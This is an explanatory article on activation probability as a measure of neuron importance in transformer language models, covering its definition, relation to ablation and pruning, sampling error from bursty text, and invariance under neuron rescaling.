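# Activation probability as a measure of neuron importance

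## Neurons, activations and the meanings of importance

Activation probability is the fraction of tokens in a body of text for which a neuron's activation is above zero. Researchers who study large language models use it as an easily computed estimate of a neuron's importance when deciding which neurons to prune, which to delete so that the model loses a particular skill, and which to label as specialised, for example in one language. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tested it as one of four scores for choosing which neurons to remove so that a model loses its ability to write code. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, list several methods that use it to identify neurons for a language or a culture, but doubt that it is suitable for culture. Whether activation probability is a good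 measure of importance depends on what a neuron does inside the model and on what "important" means.

### The feed-forward layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. Nearly all current models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers adds to it in turn. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from other positions in the text. Feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately. They hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, the numbers set by training, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

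A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. It consists of a set of input weights, an activation function and an output vector. For a token with vector x, the neuron multiplies x by its input weights, number by number, and sums the products. The activation function turns that sum into a single number, the neuron's activation on that token, written aᵢ(x) for neuron i. The layer then multiplies each neuron's output vector vᵢ by the neuron's activation and adds up the results, together with a constant vector b that some models omit:

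FF(x) = a₁(x)·v₁ + a₂(x)·v₂ + … + aₘ(x)·vₘ + b

Neuron i contributes only the term aᵢ(x)·vᵢ to this sum, so the size of its contribution is the size of its activation times the length of its output vector. For example, an activation of 1 with an output vector of length 10 contributes as much as an activation of 10 with an output vector of length 1.

Geva and colleagues studied what activates individual neurons in a model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 65,536 in all. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 text fragments that produced the highest activation in each, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron. One neuron in the first layer had its highest activations on text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer had its highest on passages about television shows. On a typical input,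 between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons fired, meaning that their activation was above zero.

### Activation functions and gates

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the oldest activation function commonly used in transformers. It leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU, in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. It multiplies an input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The sigmoid-weighted linear unit, or SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) noted in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* that its minimum is about −0.28, near z = −1.28. The three functions nearly coincide for large positive or negative inputs but differ near zero.

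| Input z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

Most current models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights and so produce two sums from the same token. One sum passes through an activation function to become the gate value, and the neuron's activation is the gate value times the other sum. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several gated designs with ReLU and GELU layers of equal size and found that gating lowered the prediction error, though the paper doesn't explain why. SwiGLU, the version that uses SiLU as the gate function, has since become standard. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

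Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, write the output of a SwiGLU layer as the same sum of activations times output vectors, but the activations have a different range. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative, in which case the layer subtracts the output vector instead of adding it.

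Work on activation frequency also covers two other kinds of unit, features and experts. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as reconstructing a model's activations from a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers often call these units features. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts. As *RouterInterp* (2026) describes, a learned router selects a few experts for each token.

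### Four senses of "important"

People who call a neuron important may mean that it fires often, which is what activation probability measures. They may mean that it changes the layer's output a great deal on the tokens where it fires. The size of that change depends on the neuron's strength when firing (its average activation over those tokens alone) and on the length of its output vector. They may mean that the model's predictions get worse without the neuron; the amount by which they get worse is the removal effect. Or they may mean that the neuron is specific to one task or subject. Its selectivity is how much more it fires on one kind of text than on another.

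A neuron can be important in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose a test text has 10,000 tokens, half Python code and half English prose, and an invented neuron fires on 100 of the code tokens, each just after an opening bracket, and on none of the prose. Its activation probability is 1%, which would put it near the bottom of most rankings by frequency. Yet it is perfectly selective for code, and its effect when it fires is large. Its activation then averages 6 and its output vector has length 2, so it adds a vector of length 12 on average, while most of its neighbours add less than 1.

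Suppose that a second neuron in the same layer has nearly identical weights. With both neurons in place, the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.99 on those 100 tokens. With one deleted, the probability is 0.97, and with both deleted it is 0.30. The loss, the standard measure of prediction error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Deleting the invented neuron alone raises the loss by about 0.02 on the 100 tokens, or 0.0002 on average over the whole text. The neuron therefore has negligible importance by frequency and almost none by removal effect, even though its contribution is large and it is a pure specialist by selectivity.

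If the twin had never existed, deleting the same neuron would have raised the average loss by about 0.012, nearly sixty times as much. Its activation probability, strength when firing and selectivity would have been the same, so no statistic of a neuron's own activations can measure whether another neuron has the same function.

Real networks show similar gaps, which researchers first noticed in networks that classify images. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports little relation between a neuron's selectivity for one class of image and the accuracy lost when researchers removed it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) responds that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Removing a unit selective for beds barely changes overall accuracy, but selectivity is a reasonable guide to the damage within a specific class. Even within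 classes the relationship is weak, since *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* gives a correlation of only about −0.22 between selectivity and the largest accuracy drop for any one class. The papers disagree partly about what to measure, and the effect of removing a neuron always depends on the dataset. This also applies to language models, where removing a neuron can have little effect on general text but hurt performance on code.

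A neuron can fire on a subject without contributing to the model's knowledge of it. Yamamoto and colleagues faced this problem when looking for neurons that support a model's knowledge of national cultures. Every question in their test set named a country, so a neuron might score highly just by responding to the country's name. To filter out such neurons, they wrote a second set of questions that a model could answer without knowing anything about the culture, because the answer was always a country mentioned in the passage.

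Pruning and unlearning both consist of removing neurons, so the removal effect is the natural measure of importance for them. The other three properties are useful for these tasks to the extent that they help predict the removal effect.

### Ablation

To ablate a neuron is to run the model with the neuron's signal taken out. The removal effect is then a difference between two losses on the same text:

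removal effect of neuron i = loss with neuron i ablated − loss of the intact model

A researcher can instead measure the drop in accuracy. Either measure requires a replacement for the missing activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero on every token, which removes the term aᵢ(x)·vᵢ from the layer's sum. Pochinkov and Schoots do this by setting the neuron's input weights, output vector and bias to zero. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a dataset. The neuron then adds the same vector on every token, which carries no information about the text but keeps the inputs to later layers closer to their usual range. The two methods differ more when a neuron's average activation is far from zero, so they hardly differ for the invented neuron, whose average is 0.06.

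The choice of replacement value can greatly affect how important a component appears. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argue that replacing a component's output deletes information that later layers would have used, and may also "spoof" those layers by looking like a signal from some other input or by clashing with what the rest of the network has computed. Only the deletion reflects how much the component mattered. Li and Janson therefore searched for the constant replacement that increased the loss least, and compared the result with the standard methods on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, in a task where the model must name the person who receives an object. For the median component, the loss increase under their method was 11.1% of the increase under zero ablation and 33.0% of the increase under mean ablation. Most of the importance measured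 by zero ablation on this task was therefore an artefact of using zero as the replacement. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the proportions may not hold for single neurons.

The importance of single neurons is also hard to measure because their effects are tiny. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured the change in loss on the model's written reasoning. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that rounding-sized disturbances alone could produce. Mishra also ranked the neurons separately on each half of the test data, and the two rankings barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.059. For groups of 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.781.

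The small individual effects also did not add up to the effect of removing neurons together. Mishra examined 50 groups of 100 neurons. In every group, the sum of the individual effects was negative, which would imply that removing the group improves the model, but removing the whole group at once increased the loss in 90% of cases. This result comes from one model and one kind of text, but it suggests caution about any judgment of a single neuron's importance, including the judgment that a measure that takes little compute has ranked it wrongly.

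### Why researchers want a cheap substitute

Measuring removal effects directly is slow. The researcher ablates one neuron, runs the model over the test data, records the loss, restores the neuron and moves on to the next. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) states that this kind of test requires n × k forward passes for n pieces of data and k components. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to prediction. Mishra's model is small by current standards and has 250,880 neurons. Testing each of them on 128 texts, the number of worked solutions in one of Mishra's calibration sets, would take about 32 million passes.

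Exhaustive ablation is also slow for larger models. In *DePass* (2025), ablating the 11,008 neurons of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat took 321 seconds. At that rate, the model's 32 layers would take nearly three hours, and the time would grow in proportion to the amount of test data. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) say in *AtP* that an exhaustive sweep could require a prohibitive amount of compute for the largest models.

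Gradients can estimate the effect of zero-ablation without ablating each neuron separately. The gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which that probability changes when the activation moves slightly. If that rate stayed constant as the activation went to zero, zero-ablating the neuron would lower the probability by the activation times the gradient. Yamamoto and colleagues use this product as their score because a single run gives it for every neuron, and *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) adopts it for the same reason. Li and Janson object that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can misjudge a component in a strongly nonlinear network. Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which a closely related approximation can miss components that matter.

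Activation statistics take even less computation. They need no gradients, correct answers or ablation, because the model already computes every neuron's activation during an ordinary forward pass. Pochinkov and Schoots ran their models on samples of 100,000 next-token predictions and updated each neuron's statistics as they went, which avoided storing the activations. A single consumer graphics card was enough for the experiments. Activation probability requires only one counter per neuron and the total number of tokens. The count does not use the neuron's output vector or the model's prediction.

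## How activation probability is defined and estimated

Pochinkov and Schoots write activation probability as I_freq. For a neuron n and a dataset D, with z(d) standing for the neuron's activation on token d, they define it as

I_freq(D, n) = (number of tokens d in D with z(d) > 0) ÷ (number of tokens in D)

A neuron that fires on 1,200 tokens out of 100,000 has an activation probability of 1.2%. An activation of exactly zero does not count as firing, and an activation of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. The dataset is part of the definition, so the same neuron can have very different activation probabilities on Python code and English prose.

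Their paper defines three other statistics of the same activations: the mean absolute value, the root mean square and the standard deviation. With N for the number of tokens and z̄ for the neuron's average activation, the formulas are

I_abs(D, n) = (1/N) · Σ |z(d)|

I_rms(D, n) = √[ (1/N) · Σ z(d)² ]

I_std(D, n) = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z(d) − z̄)² ]

Pochinkov and Schoots observe that most neurons' activations cluster around zero, and they treat zero as a default value that carries no information. I_freq is based on the intuition that nonzero activations matter to the output, while I_abs and I_rms measure how far activations are from zero. I_std is based on information theory, since a neuron whose activation varies widely can convey more information than one whose activation is constant.

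Suppose the invented neuron that fires after opening brackets has an activation of exactly 6 on 100 tokens out of 10,000 and zero on the rest. Its I_freq is 0.01, its I_abs is 0.06, and its I_rms and I_std are both about 0.6. If every activation doubled, I_abs, I_rms and I_std would double and I_freq would stay at 0.01. For a ReLU neuron, I_abs is the activation probability times the neuron's average activation when it fires.

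I_rms and I_std also correspond to the two common kinds of ablation. Zero ablation changes the activation on each token by z(d), and I_rms is the typical size of that change. Mean ablation changes it by z(d) − z̄, and I_std is the typical size of that change. Activation probability has no such counterpart, because it measures how often zero ablation would lower the activation but not by how much.

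### Origins and names

Researchers used a similar count on image networks years earlier. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, defined the average percentage of zeros, or APoZ, to find neurons that they could prune. A neuron in a convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image and produces one output at each. APoZ is the share of zeros among all of these outputs:

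APoZ = (number of outputs equal to zero) ÷ (N × M)

Here N is the number of images and M is the number of positions in each. Hu and colleagues measured APoZ on 50,000 images for VGG-16, an image classifier with ReLU neurons. They found 631 neurons with an APoZ above 90%, which means an activation probability below 10%. The average APoZ of a layer ranged from 31% in the second convolutional layer to 93% in the last.

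In a language model, tokens take the place of image positions. For ReLU neurons, activation probability is one minus APoZ. This does not hold for GELU and SiLU, whose outputs are small negative numbers for most negative inputs. A GELU neuron almost never outputs exactly zero, so nearly every one would have an APoZ close to 0%. Counting outputs above zero avoids the problem, because the outputs of all three functions are positive exactly when their inputs are.

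Pochinkov first scored feed-forward neurons only by how often their activations were positive. The score was meant for ReLU models, and Pochinkov did not expect it to work with other activation functions, but it seemed to work about as well on GELU models. The later paper with Schoots uses mean absolute activation by default and does not use frequency at all for neurons inside attention layers. Those neurons have no activation function that maps negative values to zero, so a positive value is no more a sign of activity than a negative one.

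Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, define a neuron's activation probability as the expected share of its activations that are above zero on text in a particular language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same formula. For gated neurons, Tang and colleagues check only whether the gate value is above zero. Their count can therefore differ from one based on the neuron's full activation, which is the gate value multiplied by a second value.

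*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) calls the measure activation frequency. So does *PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system that keeps the neurons that fire most often in GPU memory and leaves the others to the CPU. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) uses "activation sparsity" for the fraction of activations above zero, but *PowerInfer* defines the sparsity of a ReLU model as the proportion of neurons whose activation is zero. A sparsity of 97% in *Universal Neurons* therefore describes a neuron that nearly always fires, while in *PowerInfer* it describes a model whose neurons rarely fire.

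Recent work on pruning and fast inference also uses measures of strength. *SelectInfer* (2026) scores each neuron by the sum of its absolute activations over all tokens processed. That sum is I_abs multiplied by the number of tokens, so both measures rank neurons in the same order.

### The counting procedure

To estimate activation probability, a researcher runs text through the model and counts the tokens on which each feed-forward neuron's activation is above zero. The researcher then divides each neuron's count by the total number of tokens.

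On 100,000 tokens, the 250,880 neurons of Mishra's reasoning model produce about 25 billion activations. Storing them at two bytes each would take about 50 gigabytes, but estimating activation probability requires only a four-byte counter per neuron, or about one megabyte in total. I_abs, I_rms and I_std need only running sums of the absolute values, the squares and the activations. The model may still be too large for one graphics card. Voita and colleagues loaded one layer at a time, which let them run their main experiments on a single card with models of up to 66 billion parameters.

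Pochinkov and Schoots used samples of 100,000 next-token predictions. They cut texts off at 1,000 tokens so that each sample would include more texts and the models would be easier to compare, and they left out the final token of each text because it has no next token to predict. They also tried samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000 predictions. Using larger samples to score the neurons and evaluate the results made pruning more precisely targeted, but the time required grew in proportion to sample size, so they settled on 100,000 as a compromise.

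For RoBERTa, which is trained to fill in missing words, Pochinkov and Schoots selected 15% of the input tokens at random. As in the model's training, they masked most of these, replaced some with random tokens and left the rest unchanged. They counted activations only at the selected positions, so RoBERTa's activation probabilities mainly describe how neurons behave where a word is missing, and are not directly comparable with those from a model that reads ordinary text.

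A neuron's activation probability also depends on the state of the model. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculated the statistics on the partly pruned model before each step. They recalculated them partly because other parts of a model often take over a task when the parts that usually perform it are removed.

### Counting by neuron and counting by token

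Papers on sparse activation often report the share of a layer's neurons that fire on a given token, which is different from activation probability. The table below shows an invented layer of four neurons reading five tokens, with 1 for firing and 0 for not firing. A neuron's activation probability is the average along its row, and the share of neurons firing on a token is the average down its column.

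| Neuron | The | cat | sat | on | the | Activation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Share of neurons firing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | |

The activation probabilities average 40%, and so do the shares in the bottom row, because both averages equal the number of ones divided by the number of cells. That average does not determine any single neuron's activation probability, because it would also be 40% if all four neurons fired on two tokens each.

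In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) found that an average of only 3.0% of a layer's neurons fired on each token in T5-Base, a Google language model with ReLU neurons. They pointed out that a few neurons that always fired and many that never did could have produced a similar figure, so they counted how often each neuron fired on 409,600 tokens of web text. In the first layer, a few neurons fired on about half of the tokens, and about 93.5% of neurons fired on less than a tenth. Every neuron fired, but the least active did so on only about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four times in the sample. The other layers showed a similar pattern.

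Geva and colleagues reported that 10% to 50% of neurons are active for a typical input, which is a share of neurons, not an activation probability. *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models* (Mu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also reports a share, about 27% for the language model Qwen-14B, calculated as the percentage of neurons firing on each token, averaged over the tokens. The share helps estimate how much computation a model could skip on each token, but choosing which neurons to remove requires the separate counts for each neuron.

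### Sampling error

The fraction of sampled tokens on which the neuron fires estimates how often it would fire over all text of the same kind. If each token were an independent draw, the standard error of the estimate would be √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true activation probability and N is the number of tokens. For a neuron with a true probability of 1%, 100,000 tokens give a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, so the estimate would usually fall between 0.94% and 1.06%, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

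The relative error of the estimate is much larger for neurons that rarely fire. It is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of firings, so it is about 3% for a neuron expected to fire 1,000 times and 32% for one expected to fire 10 times. This makes the bottom of a ranking unreliable. If one neuron is expected to fire 5 times in a sample and another 10 times, the first will have an equal or higher count about 12% of the time.

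Some neurons fire so rarely that they never fire in the sample. A neuron with activation probability p has a (1 − p)ᴺ chance of never firing in N independent tokens. For a neuron that fires on 1 token in 100,000, the chance of never firing in 100,000 tokens is about 37%. If a model had 10,000 such neurons, about 3,700 of them would have a measured activation probability of zero.

A count of zero therefore sets only an upper limit on p. At 95% confidence, this limit is the solution to (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, and it is very close to 3/N. The table gives the limit for the samples in several studies, assuming their tokens are independent.

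| Study | Tokens in the sample | Highest plausible activation probability after no firings |
|---|---|---|
| Pochinkov and Schoots | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 409,600 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Song and colleagues | about 1 million | 1 in 330,000 |
| Voita and colleagues | over 20 million | 1 in 6.7 million |
| Gurnee and colleagues | 100 million | 1 in 33 million |
| Tang and colleagues | 100 million per language | 1 in 33 million |

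Even the larger samples leave some uncertainty about "dead" neurons, which seem never to fire. Voita and colleagues studied OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter version, more than 70% of neurons did not fire once in over 20 million tokens of varied text. They noted that these neurons might be unable to fire on any input, or might fire only on patterns too rare to appear in the data.

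Smaller samples make this problem worse. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) examined neurons that never fired in a batch of 8,192 tokens during training. A neuron that fires on 1 token in 10,000 would not fire in about 44% of such batches. The paper reports that some neurons that don't fire in a large batch can start firing again as training continues. However, a test at 50,000 steps out of a million suggested that, after the earliest stage of training, a neuron that doesn't fire in a batch could probably be removed without harming the model.

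### Tokens from the same document

All of these calculations are too optimistic, because the tokens in a document are not independent. As *A Gamma-Poisson Mixture Topic Model for Short Text* (2020) explains, linguists call a word "bursty" if it is likely to appear again in a document once it has appeared there. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) found that in *Don Quijote* the Spanish words for "and" and "the" occurred at nearly random intervals, while other words came in clusters. The simple standard error should therefore be about right for a neuron that fires on "and" but much too small for one that fires on a particular subject.

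If texts can be up to 1,000 tokens long, a sample of 100,000 tokens may contain only about 100 texts. For a neuron that fires only on a topic found in 1 text in 500, the chance that none of the 100 texts is about that topic is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the sample will usually contain no activations of that neuron.

An activation probability estimated from a small number of documents can be badly wrong, even if the neuron isn't especially rare. Suppose a neuron fires only in documents on one topic, which make up 1 in 500 documents, and fires on a fifth of the tokens in them. Its true activation probability is 0.04%. In 100,000 independent tokens, it would fire about 40 times, so we would almost certainly see it fire. In 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, it would usually not fire at all, giving an estimate of zero. If one of those documents happened to be on the topic, the neuron would fire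 about 200 times, giving an estimate of 0.2%, five times the true value.

Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. For the topic neuron, ρ is about 0.2 and the design effect is about 200, so the 100,000 tokens give as much information about its activation probability as about 500 independent tokens would.

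Taking shorter excerpts from more documents reduces the problem. With 1,000 excerpts of 100 tokens each, the chance of missing the topic falls from 82% to about 14% for the same total number of tokens. Pochinkov and Schoots's limit of 1,000 tokens per text helps for this reason. They also found that larger samples improved the targeting of pruning, which fits this explanation. But the larger samples presumably contained more texts as well as more tokens, so it is unclear which mattered.

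### Which tokens to count

A larger sample reduces random error, but the estimate still depends on the kind of text. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that each detect a few specific tokens, usually variants of one word. To count as a detector, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its firings. One fires on forms of "he" and "him", and another on forms of "weather". Their activation probabilities are therefore close to the frequencies of those words in the dataset. In the same model, the "he" neuron will score far higher on novels, and the "weather" neuron could score higher on a collection of forecasts.

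Common tokens have a large influence on every count. Pochinkov and Schoots list the 50 most common tokens in two of their datasets. In the Pile, a large collection of varied text, these include line breaks, full stops, commas and "the". In Python code, they include spaces, brackets, "import" and "License", which appears in the standard notices at the top of many files. In some of their evaluations, Pochinkov and Schoots ignored predictions of the 50 most common tokens to focus on more important abilities. Activation probability is not adjusted in this way, so a firing on a comma counts as much as one on a rare technical term.

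The first token of a text can also distort the count. Many models receive a special marker at the start of each text, and Voita and colleagues excluded it when looking for detectors because it caused most of the firings of many neurons. They also found neurons that fired only at the first few positions, whatever the text. If a neuron fires only on the first token, its activation probability depends entirely on text length. It is 1% for texts of 100 tokens, 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.05% for the 2,048-token texts that Voita and colleagues used to study position. A neuron that fires only after position 1,000 would seem dead in a sample of texts cut off at 1,000 tokens.

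Padding is a technical source of error. Programs often process several texts at once and fill the shorter ones with meaningless tokens to make the lengths equal. If a quarter of the positions are padding, a neuron with a true activation probability of 1% will have a measured value of 0.75% if it never fires on padding and 25.75% if it always does. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) averages absolute activations and leaves padding out of both the sum and the token count. It identifies padding with the model's attention mask, a record of which positions contain real text.

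That paper also stores one average per prompt instead of one value per token, to save memory. Researchers who count firings can likewise either pool all tokens or calculate a separate probability for each prompt and average those. Suppose a neuron fires on 5 tokens of a 10-token prompt and on none of a 990-token prompt. Pooling gives an activation probability of 0.5%, but averaging by prompt gives 25%, because it gives tokens in short prompts much more weight. Pooling follows the definition of Pochinkov and Schoots.

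Mu and colleagues counted activations only on the tokens that the model generated, arguing that only these contribute directly to the result. They also wanted to compare prompts of very different lengths, and including the prompt tokens would have mixed the effect of length with the effect of the prompt. The argument about length is a good one for their comparison, but the one about direct contribution is weaker as a general rule because attention layers carry information from the prompt to later positions. A neuron that fires while the model reads a question can affect the answer and still have a count of zero.

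The set of neurons that fire most often may depend less on the choice of text. Song and colleagues measured activation frequency in OPT-30B on datasets that tested knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning. The 20% of neurons that fired most often on one kind of task overlapped by more than 90% with the top 20% on the others. They concluded that the uneven distribution of firing comes from the model, not the dataset. This is good evidence for deciding which neurons to keep in fast memory. But pruning by frequency removes the neurons that fire least often, and a single document can change the count of such a neuron from zero to several hundred.

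## The argument that a neuron which fires often matters more

Researchers give only brief reasons for treating frequent firing as a sign of importance. Hu and colleagues wrote that a neuron whose outputs are mostly zero makes "very little contribution" to later layers and to the final result. Pochinkov and Schoots wrote that I_freq captures the intuition that "non-zero activations are important to the output". Neither paper spells out how a count of firings leads to an effect on the model, but the argument needs something like these four premises:

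1. A neuron whose activation on a token is zero adds nothing to the layer's output for that token.
2. Removing the neuron therefore changes the layer's output only on the tokens where it fires.
3. Each firing matters about equally, whichever neuron it comes from.
4. A change in the layer's output changes what the model predicts.

If all four are true, the neurons that fire most often have the largest removal effects, and a researcher can safely prune the ones that fire least.

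A ReLU neuron contributes only where it fires, because its contribution is its activation times its output vector. GELU, SiLU and gated neurons can also change the output when their activations are negative. Zero ablation of a ReLU neuron changes the layer's output only where the neuron fires, but mean ablation also changes it where the activation was zero. For the invented neuron that fires after opening brackets, mean ablation would add a vector of length 0.06 × 2 = 0.12 on each of the 9,900 tokens where the neuron doesn't fire.

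There are two empirical claims here, that all firings matter equally and that they change the model's predictions. A neuron that fires rarely may fire strongly when it does, and a model may predict just as well without a neuron if another one does the same job.

A simple equation shows how much the argument depends on these claims. For a ReLU neuron that fires at least once,

removal effect = activation probability × average effect per firing

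The equation is true by definition, because the average effect per firing is the total increase in loss over the dataset divided by the number of firings. The invented neuron's removal effect of 0.0002 is 0.01 × 0.02. If its twin had never existed, the removal effect would have been 0.012, or 0.01 × 1.2. Activation probability ranks neurons perfectly if the average effect per firing is the same for all of them, and fairly well if that effect varies much less than activation probability does.

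In the first layer of T5-Base, Li and colleagues found some neurons that fired on about half of all tokens and others that fired on about 0.001%. One of the rare neurons would need about 50,000 times the average effect per firing for its removal to matter as much. But if one neuron fires on 1% of tokens and another on 2%, the first needs only a little over twice the effect per firing to matter more. The assumption of equal effects per firing can therefore be quite wrong without changing the order of neurons at opposite ends of the ranking. The assumption matters most near the cut-off, where a researcher has to choose between neurons that fire about equally often.

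### Neurons that never fire

If a ReLU neuron never fires on a dataset, removing it doesn't change any of the model's predictions on that dataset. It adds zero to the layer's output on every token, so later layers receive the same input with or without it. This is true regardless of the length of the neuron's output vector or what the later layers do.

It also holds for any number of such neurons at once. In general, the effects of removing single neurons poorly predict the effect of removing them together, as Mishra found with groups of 100. Neurons that never fire are an exception because each contributes zero, so their total contribution is also zero.

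In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) proved a stronger version that covers every input a network could receive. For each ReLU neuron, their algorithm calculates the highest value that the weighted sum of its inputs could reach. If that value is negative, the neuron can never fire, so the algorithm deletes it. The algorithm also merges some neurons that always fire.

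Serra and colleagues tested the algorithm on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. When they trained the networks with a mild penalty on large weights, the algorithm removed an average of 18.6 neurons from the first layer and 11.1 from the second. Without the penalty, it removed none. Neurons that can never fire may therefore be rare in a network unless something in its training produces them.

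A count of zero on a dataset is weaker evidence, because the neuron might fire on other text. Deleting all the neurons that Voita and colleagues found silent in the 66-billion-parameter OPT model would leave its predictions on their sample unchanged, but could alter predictions on text with rarer patterns. Every neuron in the second half of the network fired at least occasionally, so any pruning there has to rely on the weaker parts of the argument.

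### Changes that spread to other tokens

Most neurons that fire on only 1% of tokens can affect more than 1% of predictions, because attention layers carry information between tokens. Removing such a neuron leaves its own layer's output unchanged on the other 99% of tokens, but it can still change the predictions there.

Pochinkov and Schoots write the activations inside an attention head, before its output weights, as

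Zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · Vⱼ

Here Vⱼ is a vector computed from the token at position j, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to it. If removing a neuron changes the vector at position j, then Vⱼ changes, and so can Zᵢ at every position i that gives j some weight. In a model that reads from left to right, those are position j and all later positions. Later feed-forward layers then process altered vectors at all these positions.

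Suppose that a neuron in an early layer fires only on the tenth token of a 1,000-token text. Its activation probability is 0.1%, but removing it can change the predictions at 991 of the 1,000 positions. Most of the changes may be tiny, but some could matter. For example, if the neuron fires just after an opening bracket, the model may need that signal 20 tokens later to predict the closing bracket. The neurons that Voita and colleagues describe, which fire only at the first few positions, are an extreme case because nearly every later token can draw on those positions.

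Unlike neurons in earlier layers, a neuron in the last feed-forward layer has no attention layer after it, so removing it changes predictions only on the tokens where it fires. Its activation probability is therefore an upper limit on the share of predictions affected.

APoZ has a similar problem in image networks. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 14 × 14 = 196 positions per image, the average APoZ is 93%. A neuron with that APoZ could still be active at about 14 positions in every image. If it detects something small, it will output zero over most of the image even when correct classification depends on it. A high share of zeros across positions therefore doesn't mean that a neuron contributes to few decisions.

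### Rescaling a neuron

The main advantage of activation probability over measures of activation strength is that it doesn't depend on the scale of a neuron's activations, which is partly arbitrary. A ReLU neuron with input weights w, bias β and output vector v has activation a(x) = ReLU(w·x + β) and adds a(x)·v to the layer's output. Multiplying w and β by any positive number c and dividing v by c multiplies the activation by c, but changes neither what the neuron adds to the output nor how often it fires.

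For any z, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), because both sides equal c·z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The new activation is therefore c·a(x), and the neuron's contribution becomes

c·a(x) · (v/c) = a(x)·v

Suppose we multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive constant c and divide its output weights by c. Its activation on token x changes from a(x) to c·a(x), but the network still computes the same function. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this for any neuron in a fully connected ReLU network. Since c is positive, c·a(x) is above zero exactly when a(x) is, so the neuron fires on the same tokens as before.

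| Quantity | Effect of the rescaling |
|---|---|
| Activation probability | Unchanged |
| Mean absolute activation (I_abs) | Multiplied by c |
| Root mean square and standard deviation | Multiplied by c |
| Length of the output vector | Divided by c |
| I_abs × length of the output vector | Unchanged |
| Removal effect | Unchanged |

With c = 1/100, the invented neuron's activation when it fires falls from 6 to 0.06, and the length of its output vector rises from 2 to 200. Its I_abs drops from 0.06 to 0.0006, so a researcher might prune the neuron instead of keeping it. The model's output is the same in both cases, and the neuron's activation probability is still 1%.

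*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling each neuron by its own constant can put a ranking by variance into any order, except for neurons whose variance is zero. The same is true of a ranking by I_abs, except for neurons that never fire.

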